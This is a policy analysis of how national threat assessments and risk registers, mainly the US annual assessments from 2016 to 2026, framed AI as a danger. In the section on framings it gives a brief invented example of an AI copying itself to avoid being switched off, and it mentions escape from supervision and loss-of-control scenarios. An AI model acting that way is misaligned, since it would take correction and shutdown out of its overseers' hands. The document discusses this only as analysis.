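# How National Threat Assessments Have Portrayed Artificial Intelligence, 2016 to 2026

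## What threat assessments and risk registers are, and how they classify a danger

Governments publish two main kinds of document about the dangers their countries face. A threat assessment is an intelligence or security agency's judgement of who or what may harm the country. It usually looks about a year ahead and groups dangers by hostile actor. A risk register is a government list of possible emergencies, malicious or accidental, each scored for likelihood and potential damage. Between 2016 and 2026, both began to cover artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that recognise images, write text and increasingly act without step-by-step instructions.

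How officials describe AI in these documents matters because each description suggests a different remedy. Stronger network defences help against a hacker who uses AI, but they do little about an AI system that goes wrong by itself. Scholars also study such descriptions as securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified.

### Who writes them, and for whom

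The American document is the Annual Threat Assessment, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. *The 2024 IC Annual Threat Assessment* (2024), written by Sydney Seiler for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces the series to 2006 and the first Director of National Intelligence, John Negroponte. Congress made the assessment a legal requirement in December 2020, through Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021.

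That provision, now in the U.S. Code, requires the director to send the intelligence and armed services committees of Congress an unclassified report on worldwide threats by the first Monday in February each year. The director may attach a classified annex, but only to protect intelligence sources and methods. If the committees ask, the director must also testify in public, and a closed hearing on classified matters can follow directly. ODNI has released some editions after the deadline, including the first under the law, in April 2021, and the 2026 edition, in March.

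The public text is only part of a larger body of work. In *The 2016 National Threat Assessment*, the security technologist Schneier (2016) described that year's US assessment as an unclassified summary of a much longer classified document. The foreword to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) offers policymakers further information "in a classified setting". The 2026 edition mainly covers the year ahead and uses information available by 14 March.

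The National Intelligence Council, a body inside ODNI whose officers each cover a region or a subject, is largely responsible for getting the agencies to agree on the wording. According to ODNI, the council worked with every intelligence agency and the wider government on the 2026 text. CSIS's *What Happened at the Trump Administration’s Annual Threat Assessment Hearing?* reports that the job takes months. Under the law, the director must act "in coordination with" the agency heads, which is a weaker requirement than unanimity and gives no agency a veto. Seiler praises the result as honest about dissent. Neither the law nor the 2026 foreword explains how the agencies resolve disagreements over wording, though a text reviewed by so many people probably drifts towards wording that nobody objects to.

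The UK government's equivalent is the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July as the external version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It is written for people who prepare for emergencies, including businesses and voluntary groups, whereas the American report goes first to legislators. It also covers a longer period. For the 2023 edition, officials assessed malicious risks over two years and non-malicious ones, such as severe weather, over five, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*.

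Security services in several other countries publish yearly reports, or their chiefs give yearly speeches. Most of these are threat assessments in the American sense and are mainly about hostile states, spies and terrorists.

### How agencies express probability

Intelligence analysts rarely know what a rival will do, so they use fixed probability words such as "likely" or "almost certainly", known as estimative language. The October 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the Iraq War, contained unexplained statements of confidence, according to the National Intelligence University, a federal college for intelligence staff. That flawed estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress to order in 2004 that evaluators check how well analysts express uncertainty. A directive to the agencies followed in 2007.

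The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives analysts a choice between two sets of terms and ties both to the same percentages:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
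| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Seiler quotes two sentences on North Korea from the 2024 assessment that illustrate the scale. The agencies wrote that the country "probably has begun shipping munitions to Russia", which means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. They also wrote that its leader, Kim Jong Un, "almost certainly has no intentions of negotiating away his nuclear program", which means at least 95 per cent. The first statement leaves up to a 45 per cent chance that no shipments had begun, which a casual reader would hardly guess from "probably".

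Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support that judgement. An analyst might, for example, have excellent evidence that an attack is unlikely. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Many common words are not on the scale. "Could", "may" and "might" mean only that something is conceivable, whether the chance is 2 per cent or 60. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers released by the CIA, found satisfactory agreement on what "likely" and "probable" mean, but not on "possible" or "might". The policy officers also consistently read the expressions as lower probabilities than the analysts did. A warning that AI "could" help criminals is therefore much harder to prove wrong than a forecast that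 it "will likely" help them.

### Actors and events

Analysts usually judge a threat by an actor's intent and capability, meaning what it wants to do and what it is able to do. An ally with nuclear missiles has the capability to do terrible harm but no intent, while a small extremist group may have the intent but not the capability. The 2021 American assessment judged that Beijing, Moscow, Tehran and Pyongyang had "demonstrated the capability and intent" to advance their interests at America's expense. The passage appears in the Federalist Society's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*. Those four countries were four of that edition's six main subjects.

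Technologies fit this scheme badly. Software that writes computer code makes whoever uses it more capable, but it belongs to no particular enemy, and much of it comes from domestic companies. An analyst who wants to include AI will therefore tend to link it to an actor, as in China's AI or a terrorist's use of AI. A danger with no hostile owner, such as an AI system that fails or acts against its operators' wishes, has no obvious heading.

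Threat assessments tend to focus on dangers that come from an enemy, but they can include others. The web page for ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* lists environmental and natural resources issues among the series' subjects, and these can include dangers without intent, such as drought. The 2026 edition covers AI and quantum computing in a short, separate chapter called "Technological Challenges". A separate chapter leaves room for dangers that do not come from an enemy, though it need not cover them.

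Another difficulty is whether an AI system might itself count as the actor. *Converging Risks* (2026), a study by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, starts from the common security formula that risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat means actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let a threat do damage, and consequence means the resulting harm. These terms are easy to apply to a hacker attacking a hospital. For a powerful AI system that escapes supervision, *Converging Risks* argues, threat and vulnerability blur because weak oversight is what lets the system become a threat. People who think only humans can be actors will find this worry overdrawn, while those who think an AI system may become an actor will find a list of human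 enemies incomplete. The formula cannot settle that dispute, since each side has decided who counts as an actor before using it.

A risk register avoids the problem by starting from events, so an emergency can qualify even if nobody meant harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the July 2026 edition of the British register added scenarios for cyber attacks on water infrastructure and police systems, and for a mass computer failure that needs no attacker, like the one a faulty CrowdStrike software update caused in 2024.

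For each risk in the register, officials describe and then score a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning a severe but plausible version of one event, such as a dam failing above a town. They can't score "AI becomes steadily more capable" this way because it has no date and no casualties to estimate. Britain covers such long-running problems, or chronic risks, in a separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025).

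Registers can also leave out a cause. The UK Cabinet Office selects a representative set of risks, rather than every risk, so that planners can prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital needs the same generators whether a storm, a saboteur or a faulty AI system cuts the power. This is a sensible way to plan, but it means AI could contribute to several of the listed emergencies without being named in any of them.

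### Five framings and a test

Official descriptions of AI as a danger fall into five broad framings, which differ in who or what causes the harm and what part the AI plays in it.

In the tool framing, AI makes an existing actor, such as a hacker or a propagandist, faster, cheaper or more capable. An agency using this framing might write, "Fraudsters will use AI to imitate the voices of their victims' relatives." (This example and the similar ones below are invented.) The fraudsters cause the harm, and they would telephone people without AI too, only less convincingly.

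"The rival navy is fitting its missiles with AI that recognises ships" also involves a human enemy. But the AI is part of a military capability, as it is in targeting systems and uncrewed vehicles, so this is the weapon framing. The border between the weapon and tool framings is a matter of convention. A soldier who uses a chatbot to draft propaganda falls under the tool framing, as fraudsters do.

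The competition framing treats a rival's lead in a technology as the danger, without stating what the rival might do with it. For example, "The rival state may lead the world in AI within ten years" mentions no attack. A quick way to recognise this framing is to imagine a close ally achieving the same lead. If the same technology no longer seems dangerous, the sentence was about rivalry.

The sentence "Attackers could feed false readings to the AI that balances the electricity grid" uses the vulnerability framing, which treats AI as a weak point that people can deceive or disrupt in the systems that depend on it. The sentence "The AI that balances the electricity grid could misread a routine fault and black out a city" uses the autonomous-risk framing, in which the harm comes from the system's own behaviour rather than from an attacker.

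Autonomous risk ranges from the grid accident, at the mild end, to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example of a loss-of-control warning is "An AI system could copy itself to other computers to avoid being switched off." The Federation of American Scientists treats accidents and uncontrollable systems as separate traditions of thought, and points out that people use the word "safety" for both. Both belong under one framing here because neither requires an enemy to act. However, an agency can warn of accidents without warning of loss of control, so it matters which one it meant.

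One sentence can contain two framings. "The rival army is rushing armed drones into service that may fire without orders" describes two harms, and the test works if applied to each separately. The army may attack with its drones, which is the weapon framing with a human cause. A drone may also shoot when nobody told it to, which is autonomous risk. Air defences address the first harm, while testing or an agreement between the two armies about human control would be more useful against the second. Counting the sentence only as a weapon would leave out the autonomous risk, and counting it only as autonomous risk would suggest a worry about AI in general, when the concern may have been only about a careless enemy.

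### What the public texts leave out

Public assessments are selective, and not only because of secrecy. A commentary from the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, found intelligence leaders "conflicted about how much of their knowledge belongs in the public domain". It also discusses a columnist's charge that the American report is fear-mongering and overstates threats. The director has a motive to overstate them. Schneier described the 2016 release as the director's chance to set priorities and prepare Congress for budget requests.

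The government in office also influences threat assessments. ODNI's standards require analysts to keep policy preferences out of their judgements. Yet Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, told the Senate that the 2026 assessment followed the structure of priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy (Gabbard, 2026), and the assessment's foreword credits the president with "sealing the U.S.–Mexico border". O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, argued that June in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* that the choice of Bill Pulte as acting director pointed to a more political role for the office. The following month, Curlee (2026) argued in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and withdrawn security clearances were teaching intelligence staff to keep silent. These are critics' arguments, not findings, but they are a reason for caution when an American edition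 adds or drops a subject after a change of government, because the analysts' views may not have changed.

A danger missing from a national risk register may appear in another government register, so its absence does not show that the government has not considered it. In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, a British member of parliament, asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology ministry kept a separate AI risk register which did include loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not say whether the next National Risk Register would include them.

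## United States, 2016 to 2019: from unreliable machines to rivals' capabilities

From 2016 to 2019 the American assessment was called the Worldwide Threat Assessment. The Director of National Intelligence submitted it to the Senate as written testimony and answered questions about it at a public hearing. The main passages on AI were a few paragraphs at most and always appeared next to passages on other new technologies. They are short enough to compare almost word by word across editions.

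In 2016 the agencies worried mostly that AI could make mistakes and that attackers could fool it. By 2019 they were describing an international race to develop AI, and they expected hostile states to use it to fake videos. The change was uneven, however. The agencies mentioned no rival in their 2018 passage on AI, and in 2019 they added a new warning about machines behaving unexpectedly.

### 2016: machines that make mistakes

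*Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Clapper, 2016), a 29-page statement, contains two paragraphs on AI. James Clapper, President Obama's Director of National Intelligence, submitted it to the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees on 9 February. The AI paragraphs are in the first chapter, "Cyber and Technology", between the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to the internet) and foreign data science.

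He began by distinguishing two kinds of AI. Narrow AI carries out specialised tasks such as speech recognition. General AI, which he described as "perhaps still decades away", would reproduce many aspects of human thought. Clapper attached no particular danger to general AI. His warnings were about what would follow as people used AI more widely, and he listed five implications of "broader AI deployment":

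- greater vulnerability to cyberattack
- difficulty with attribution, which means establishing who is responsible for something
- advances in foreign weapons and intelligence systems
- accidents, and disputes over who is liable for them
- unemployment

Only the third item requires a foreign rival. An American company that installed AI could cause accidents or unemployment, or become easier to hack, without any foreign involvement. Clapper did write that foreign governments were increasing their AI research, but he noted in the same sentence that the United States led the world in it. Unemployment is an odd item for a threat assessment and fits none of the five framings, because AI causes it by working well, without any attack or malfunction.

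Clapper's only real-world evidence came from the stock market, where automated trading had already caused large price swings. He attributed these to false data and "unanticipated algorithm behaviors", which belong to different framings. If a program sells shares after reading a hoax news story, the hoaxer has exploited a weakness, which fits the vulnerability framing. If programs keep selling in response to one another's sales until prices collapse, no hoaxer is involved. This is autonomous risk, though a mild form of it because people can still halt the trading. The example is also weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because a trading program can follow simple fixed rules that few people would call intelligent. Clapper used "AI systems" and "automated systems" interchangeably.

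Most of his second paragraph is about attackers. "AI systems are susceptible to a range of disruptive and deceptive tactics", he wrote, and people might find these tactics hard to anticipate or quickly understand. An attacker might be able to damage critical infrastructure or national security networks by misleading automated systems. Later in the chapter he added that the spread of AI in public utilities and health care would worsen the effects of hackers tampering with data. He also saw benefits, including greater efficiency and the automated defence of computer networks.

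The 2016 assessment therefore portrays AI mainly as a vulnerability, which suggests caution about where to install it and what to let it decide. The assessment is less clear about how probable any of this was. Neither paragraph uses a term from the agencies' probability scale, and Clapper wrote only that things "might" happen.

At the afternoon hearing, Clapper reduced the subject to one sentence, saying that AI would let computers "make autonomous decisions about data and physical systems" and could disrupt labour markets. No senator asked him about it, according to the transcript (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States*, 2017). They asked about the Islamic State, encrypted messages, heroin, North Korea and Iran. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, came closest when he commended Clapper for recognising the need for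 "forward-leaning thinking" about AI and other technologies, but he then turned to encryption.

AI appeared near the front of the document, but Clapper stated in his introduction that the order of topics did not necessarily reflect their importance. Dan Coats, then a senator from Indiana, asked him why. Clapper replied that he disliked ranking threats because "any of them can leap up and bite us". Coats observed that cyber and technology still came first. Within fifteen months, Coats had become Director of National Intelligence and submitted the assessment himself.

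The press had paid more attention than the senators. *Intelligence chief warns of threats from AI*, a report in the Washington political newspaper The Hill based on Clapper's prepared remarks, quoted his full list of implications and the line about deceptive tactics, and mentioned the stock market. It left out the benefits and the estimate that general AI might be decades away. It also set his remarks beside an open letter from the previous year, signed by Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The letter was reasonable background, but Clapper had written nothing about autonomous weapons. His closest item was about advances in foreign weapons. Readers could easily have concluded that he shared the letter's worry, when he had mostly written about unreliable and hackable software.

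### 2017: the same list with a new subject

In *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, Coats (2017) moved AI from the cyber chapter to a new one, "Emerging and Disruptive Technologies", which also covered genome editing, the Internet of Things and semiconductors. The assessment is dated 11 May, less than four months after President Trump took office. To explain why AI was attracting attention, Coats cited semi-autonomous cars, digital assistants and a program's victory over the world champion at the board game Go. He repeated Clapper's sentence about America's lead and growing foreign research almost word for word, and added that foreign governments were now writing AI into their science and technology strategies.

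The list of implications that follows has the same five items as in 2016, in the same order and nearly the same words. Clapper had attributed them to "broader AI deployment", whereas Coats attributed them to "our adversaries' abilities to use AI" and called the implications "potentially profound and broad".

This changes the meaning of every item, even though the items are nearly the same. Neither director explained each item, so the readings below are unofficial and follow the most natural interpretation.

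| Item on both lists | If it follows from "broader AI deployment" (2016) | If it follows from "our adversaries' abilities to use AI" (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to cyberattack | Attackers can fool or break the AI that Americans rely on | Attackers use AI to break into American systems |
| Difficulty with attribution | With more automation, it is harder to tell who or what caused an incident | Attackers use AI to hide their identity |
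| Foreign weapons and intelligence systems | As AI spreads, it also reaches foreign armies and spies | Rivals build AI into their weapons and espionage |
| Accidents and liability | An American firm's AI injures someone, and a court decides who pays | A rival's system goes wrong, and it is unclear who would sue whom |
| Unemployment | Employers replace workers with software | There is no obvious connection |

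The first row shows the largest reversal. In 2016 AI was the weak point, which an attacker could exploit without using AI. By 2017 AI was the attacker's tool, and the weak point could be any computer. The framing changed from vulnerability to tool, although the phrase hardly changed. The second and third items also suit the new subject well, perhaps better than the old one.

The last two items do not fit the sentence's new opening. A rival's AI industry might put Americans out of work, and a foreign drone might crash, but liability is a matter for courts and insurers, and it is hard to see why an intelligence agency would associate it with an enemy's use of AI. The drafters most likely rewrote the opening and left the rest of the sentence alone. The change looks deliberate, because Coats had already written at the start of the chapter that advances in AI "enable new military capabilities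 for our adversaries".

The edit also changes how a legislator might respond to the list. If accidents follow from the wider use of AI, Congress might consider testing requirements or liability law at home. The edited list still mentions accidents but attributes them to adversaries' use of AI, so it no longer gives Americans a reason to worry about their own systems. The natural responses are then to spy on adversaries' programmes and to stay ahead of them.

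Coats also dropped the distinction between narrow and general AI. The 2017 edition's passage on AI never mentions general AI, so it does not indicate whether machines with broadly human abilities were near or far. Clapper had defined general AI and given a rough timescale for it, but had not warned about it. Losing his warning about deceptive tactics and his stock-market example mattered more, because both had shown people with AI in their systems what could go wrong.

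Part of the earlier concern remained in the chapter on cyber threats, though without the term AI. Coats wrote there that the dangers were greater because Americans kept handing over decisions, sensing and identity checks to "potentially vulnerable automated systems". This is Clapper's argument, which places some of the responsibility on the United States. Coats's passage on AI leaves it out.

Neither text gives a reason for the new wording. The government, the director and the arrangement of chapters had all changed, and any of these could have contributed. The analysts may have come to see AI differently, but a sentence in which only the beginning changed is weak evidence of that.

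### 2018: concerns without an adversary

The next *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Coats, 2018), dated 13 February 2018, again placed AI under "Emerging and Disruptive Technology", this time with biotechnology, communications technology and advanced materials. The passage is shorter than in either previous year and no longer includes the list of five implications.

Coats predicted that the spread of AI "is likely to prompt new national security concerns". Unlike the AI passages of 2016 and 2017, this one uses a term from the probability scale, on which "likely" means a 55 to 80 per cent chance. But the probability adds little, because "new national security concerns" is so vague that the prediction would probably come true in any year.

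Coats's examples are also puzzling. He wrote that existing machine learning, meaning software that improves by finding patterns in data, could automate much of the work in satellite imagery analysis and cyber defence. American agencies do both jobs themselves and would presumably like to do them faster. Clapper had counted automated network defence among the benefits of AI only two years earlier.

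These examples can be read as dangers. Satellites take far more pictures than people can examine, so a country with few trained analysts misses a great deal. If software can pick out a new runway or a ship that has left port, such a country could watch American forces much more closely. Better automated defences would likewise make foreign networks harder for American spies to enter. The tool framing is the closest match for Coats's examples, although he did not explain this reasoning or say which country would use the tools.

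He also expected AI to cause "socioeconomic challenges", including effects on employment and privacy. Both earlier lists had included jobs, but privacy was new. The foreword to the 2018 edition does not name AI, but it explains why unemployment could matter to national security, which the earlier editions had not done. It says that slow growth and "technology-induced disruptions in job markets" feed populism in advanced industrial countries, and links populism to a nationalism that creates tension between states.

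The AI passage no longer mentioned accidents, machines being deceived, or adversaries with AI. The chapter's introduction warned that emerging technology in general would help adversaries develop more powerful weapons, but the document no longer linked that threat specifically to AI. This edition is therefore hard to reconcile with a steady shift towards rivalry beginning with the 2017 wording.

### 2019: a race, a surprise and a fake

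The 2019 edition, issued on 29 January (US Intelligence Community, 2019), discusses AI in the most competitive context of the four. The 2018 edition had separate chapters on emerging technology and on economic competition, including China's acquisition of American technology. The 2019 edition combines them under the heading "Emerging and Disruptive Technologies and Threats to Economic Competitiveness". The chapter opens with a forecast that the innovations behind military and economic strength will increasingly come from outside the United States as the American lead in science and technology shrinks. It adds that leaders including Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin see strong domestic science as essential to national power.

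AI received its own sub-heading, "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy", and three sentences. In the first, the agencies judged that a "global race to develop artificial intelligence" was likely to speed up the creation of very capable systems for particular applications. Clapper had called such systems narrow AI. General AI was still absent. The sentence does not identify who is racing, but the introduction had discussed Xi, Putin and a shrinking lead, so most readers would have known. The sentence fits the competition framing, since it describes no attack. The passage also omits the assurance, given in both 2016 and 2017, that America led the world in AI research.

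In the second sentence, the agencies said AI-enhanced systems were "likely to be trusted with increasing levels of autonomy and decisionmaking", which would create economic, military, ethical and privacy problems for "the world". These were no longer problems only for the United States, and they could arise without an enemy causing them.

In the third sentence, the most unusual in the four editions, the agencies warned that when several advanced AI systems interact, the unexpected results could "increase the risk of economic miscalculation or battlefield surprise". They gave no example, but this could happen if one navy's drones automatically closed in on any vessel that turned towards them, and another navy's ships automatically treated an approaching drone as an attack. Even if each system worked as its designers intended, together they could start a fight before officers on either side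 noticed.

This is autonomous risk, and it works like the trading programs Clapper had written about three years earlier, which set one another off. But the setting now includes war, where a mistake can kill people, and a country can't remove the danger by improving its own machines, because someone else controls the other half of the interaction. Rivals would need some shared understanding of how their systems behave. A race works against this, since a country that fears falling behind has a reason to put its systems into service before testing them properly. The agencies mentioned the race and the surprise two sentences apart and did not comment on the tension.

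The sentence does not support a much stronger reading. "Could" is not on the probability scale, and an unexpected clash between two systems is an accident, far short of loss of control. Language about human control of AI appeared later, in the 2026 edition.

The most concrete prediction about AI in 2019 was in another chapter, "Online Influence Operations and Election Interference". The agencies wrote that America's enemies and rivals "probably will attempt to use deep fakes" or similar technology to strengthen influence campaigns against the United States and its allies. Deepfakes are realistic but false images, recordings or videos that software generates, such as a film of a politician giving a speech that never took place.

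This is a clear example of the tool framing, since foreign states were already spreading falsehoods on social media and the software would make those falsehoods more convincing. It is also closer to a testable forecast than the earlier passages, because it names a type of actor, a technique and a purpose, and gives a probability. But even a failed attempt would fulfill it, and the agencies gave no date, although the chapter begins with the 2020 elections.

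Senators said much more about AI in 2019 than in 2016, mainly about China and deepfakes. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2019), the chairman, Richard Burr, opened by naming deepfakes and AI among future threats. Warner, by then vice chairman, accused China of trying "by hook or by crook" to catch up with and overtake the United States in technologies including AI. Coats told the committee that adversaries were "investing heavily" in AI and other new technologies.

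Burr asked how worried Americans should be about foreign adversaries getting hold of the enormous quantities of data that he said companies were gathering to feed "data-hungry" AI algorithms. Christopher Wray, the director of the FBI, called it a great concern and described foreign states hiring criminal hackers. When Burr asked which uses of the data worried them most, Coats pointed to China's resources. Wray said that the better adversaries become at exploiting large data sets, the harder it is for American agencies to recruit and keep human sources. He didn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that records of someone's travel, contacts and spending could reveal that the person is working for the Americans.

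Warner said deepfakes would make it "exponentially harder" to deal with foreign accounts that pose as Americans, and asked how the government and social media companies could alert the public. Wray talked about better cooperation with the companies and did not address the fakes themselves. Angus King, an independent from Maine, then asked whether the FBI would tell a candidate if it found that a foreign power had made a deepfake of them. Wray said that the Justice Department had a procedure for notifying victims, which it had recently made more flexible for cases of foreign influence, and that he would expect to follow it. King replied that a warning a month after the election would not do "anybody any good". The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes that June.

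None of these questions dealt with interacting AI systems or surprise on the battlefield. Of the witnesses, Robert Cardillo came closest to Clapper's earlier worry about deceived machines. He ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, and Senator Roy Blunt asked him whether hackers could corrupt the commercial images it increasingly used. Cardillo answered that every new supplier brought its own weaknesses, then raised deepfakes unprompted. He said his agency's job was to establish the truth and report it, and that this would become much harder in a world where "we can't agree on what's true".

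## United States, 2020 to 2026: competition with China, generative AI and human control

The agencies published no new edition for more than two years after the 2019 one. When they resumed in April 2021, they described technology mainly as something China was trying to dominate. By 2024 they were also warning about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. In 2026 they added a concern about keeping AI systems under human control and dropped their warnings about AI-made propaganda.

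### 2020: the missing edition

The gap goes back to the hearing of January 2019. The intelligence chiefs told senators that North Korea was unlikely to give up all its nuclear weapons and that Iran was still keeping to the nuclear agreement, which President Trump had abandoned. The next day Trump called them "extremely passive and naive" about Iran.

A year later, ODNI officials quietly asked the House and Senate intelligence committees not to hold public hearings on the new assessment, according to an unnamed source in CNN's *Intelligence officials ask Congress not to hold threats hearings after angering Trump* (2020). The source still expected ODNI to publish the report. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House committee, invited acting director Joseph Maguire to testify on 12 February, but that hearing did not happen either. An ODNI spokesperson told reporters that talks about timing were "productive",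 according to CBS News' *House intel briefing on worldwide threat assessment delayed*.

By March a final draft existed but was still classified. Two officials who had read it told Walcott (2020, *The Trump Administration Is Stalling an Intel Report*) that it warned the country was unprepared for a global pandemic. By then Trump had dismissed Maguire after a disagreement about Russian meddling in the 2020 election and temporarily replaced him with Richard Grenell, a political ally. In July the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft (2020) wrote that the agencies under Grenell had resisted any public testimony.

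The administration gave no reason for the delay, so any explanation relies on unnamed officials and on timing. The agencies most likely wanted to avoid contradicting the president in public again. The pandemic is a weak explanation because officials were already resisting a hearing in January.

Disputes over Iran, North Korea and Russia, rather than AI, were probably why the assessment went unpublished. Walcott listed the shrinking American lead in AI among the subjects on which the administration's initiatives had matched the agencies' concerns. The account of AI was withheld with the rest of the assessment, which the law did not require the director to publish until that December.

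### 2021 to 2023: technology as China's ambition

On 13 April, Avril Haines, President Biden's Director of National Intelligence, released the first edition under the new law, ODNI's *2021 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2021). Its opening chapter was on China. Delaney wrote in the South China Morning Post article *US intelligence assessment moves China to the top of the threat list* that the assessment had picked up where the Trump administration left off.

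In that chapter the agencies called China "the top threat to US technological competitiveness" and described how it used public investment, espionage and theft to catch up. This is the competition framing, although the chapter does not name AI. A short section called "Emerging Technology" came much later in the document, after the sections on the pandemic and climate change. ODNI (2021) explained in the foreword that it dealt with technology "primarily in the sections on threat actors, such as China and Russia". Coats had attributed the dangers of AI to adversaries' use of it in 2017, and the arrangement of the whole document now encouraged analysts to do the same.

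The 2022 edition again had a heading for technology. ODNI dated the next edition 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and made generative AI familiar to the public. Readers were still interested mainly in the passages on China. Andrew Erickson's *ODNI's "Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community"* (2023), for example, reproduces those passages for people who follow China's military. The 2024 edition was the first for which the agencies had a full year of generative AI to consider.

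### 2024: an industrial age

ODNI released its 2024 threat assessment on 11 March, with information up to 22 January (ODNI, 2024). Its main passage on AI is under the heading "Disruptive Technology", which also covers stealth materials and biotechnology. ODNI wrote that new machine learning models were "moving AI into its industrial age". It said the economic effects could be huge "for both winners and followers", and that there could be unintended consequences, from "rampant deepfakes and misinformation" to AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons.

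"Unintended" is a strange word for these harms, since people who make fake videos or viruses usually mean to. The agencies were presumably thinking of the companies that build the models, which do not intend such uses. On this reading, the sentence still treats AI as a tool but leaves out the hackers and poisoners who would use it. "Unintended" could also cover software that produces a virus nobody asked for, but nothing in the surrounding text suggests that the agencies meant this. They did not use a term from their probability scale for any of these harms.

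On the same page, the agencies also wrote about medicine. Developing a drug takes more than ten years on average and costs billions of dollars, and AI can shorten the search by predicting how a molecule will behave in the body. The agencies treated this as an example of China's ambitions and did not connect it with their remark about chemical weapons a few lines earlier, although a model that can identify poisonous molecules for a chemist trying to avoid them can also help someone look for poisons. The section on chemical weapons, two pages later, does not mention AI, so an official working on chemical weapons who read only that section would have missed the warning.

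The agencies were more definite about fakes. They wrote that Russia "is using AI to create deepfakes" and was learning to make ones that could fool experts. They thought people in war zones and politically unstable places might be among the most valuable targets. A family in a town under bombardment, for example, has little chance of checking whether a recording of the mayor telling everyone to leave is real. China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence operations, and the agencies wrote that Russia "may" do so.

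The agencies also predicted that over the next several years governments were "likely" to use generative AI for transnational repression, the intimidation of critics who have moved abroad. They did not explain how. A security service that once needed a reader of Uyghur or Farsi for every few dozen exiles might have software read thousands of people's posts and draft the threats. The agencies reported that at least 74 countries had hired private companies for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, so such a service already had potential buyers.

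The military material was in the chapter on China. China's armed forces were researching AI for missile guidance, target detection and identification, and autonomous systems. A state-owned enterprise had signalled that it would invest at least $13.7 billion in AI and other new industries.

Officials at the hearing that accompanied the 2024 assessment said more about AI-made propaganda than about anything else AI might do, judging by the quotations in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Haines said Russia was using AI tools in its influence campaigns in Ukraine. William Burns, the CIA director, described AI-generated videos that hostile groups in the Arabian Peninsula hoped would inspire lone attackers. Brett Holmgren, the State Department's intelligence chief, expected generative AI to let poorly funded groups try to interfere in elections.

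### 2025: every danger has an owner

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and ODNI published the next edition in March. It has two main parts, one on criminals and terrorists and one on hostile states, and no technology chapter. AI appears only in the sections on China and Russia.

The new arrangement therefore left no place for dangers that were not tied to a foreign actor. The remarks about AI's industrial age, computer viruses and chemical weapons disappeared, as did the forecast about repression abroad. The passages on cyber attacks by states or criminals do not mention AI, and neither do the sections on Iran and North Korea. The new arrangement is enough to explain why most of these dangers were dropped, though the agencies may have thought they had lessened.

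ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy designed to replace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power" by 2030. The agencies were almost certain that the strategy existed, but they gave no probability that it would succeed, and some of their evidence suggested it might not. China could make 7-nanometre chips, for example, but they expected it to struggle to produce them well in large numbers without the most advanced manufacturing machines, which export controls prevent it from buying.

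The agencies also wrote that the Chinese military "probably" planned to use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks". In 2024, pro-China accounts had already used AI-generated news presenters and profile pictures to intensify American arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion. The agencies thought AI would help China avoid detection. These claims present AI as a tool, and they are better supported than similar claims from 2019, when deepfakes were still a forecast.

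Russia was behind China in AI but ahead in using it in combat. Its few domestic chipmakers had advanced only as far as 65-nanometre chips, and the agencies called its AI applications "nascent". But Russia was deploying them in Ukraine, including in counter-drone equipment, and the agencies judged that this "probably will further hone Russian tactics" for any later war with the United States or its NATO allies. This is the weapon framing, and the concern is that Russia was learning what worked against Western equipment, which a country at peace cannot easily do.

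The 2025 edition gives the purposes of Russian deepfakes as spreading misinformation, influencing foreigners and stoking fear. Defense One later wrote, unfairly, that the edition noted the deepfakes without describing their intent.

### 2026: control of the machines

The March 2026 edition puts its technology chapter directly after the one on threats to the homeland and before the sections on war, cyber attacks and individual countries. AI is the chapter's first subject. The editions of 2017 to 2019 also had technology chapters, and those of 2021 and 2024 had technology headings. AI had its own sub-heading in 2019. *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, by the British think tank BISI, is therefore wrong to call the 2026 chapter the first dedicated section on technology. Its prominent position was new, though, and let the agencies write about AI without first linking it to an enemy.

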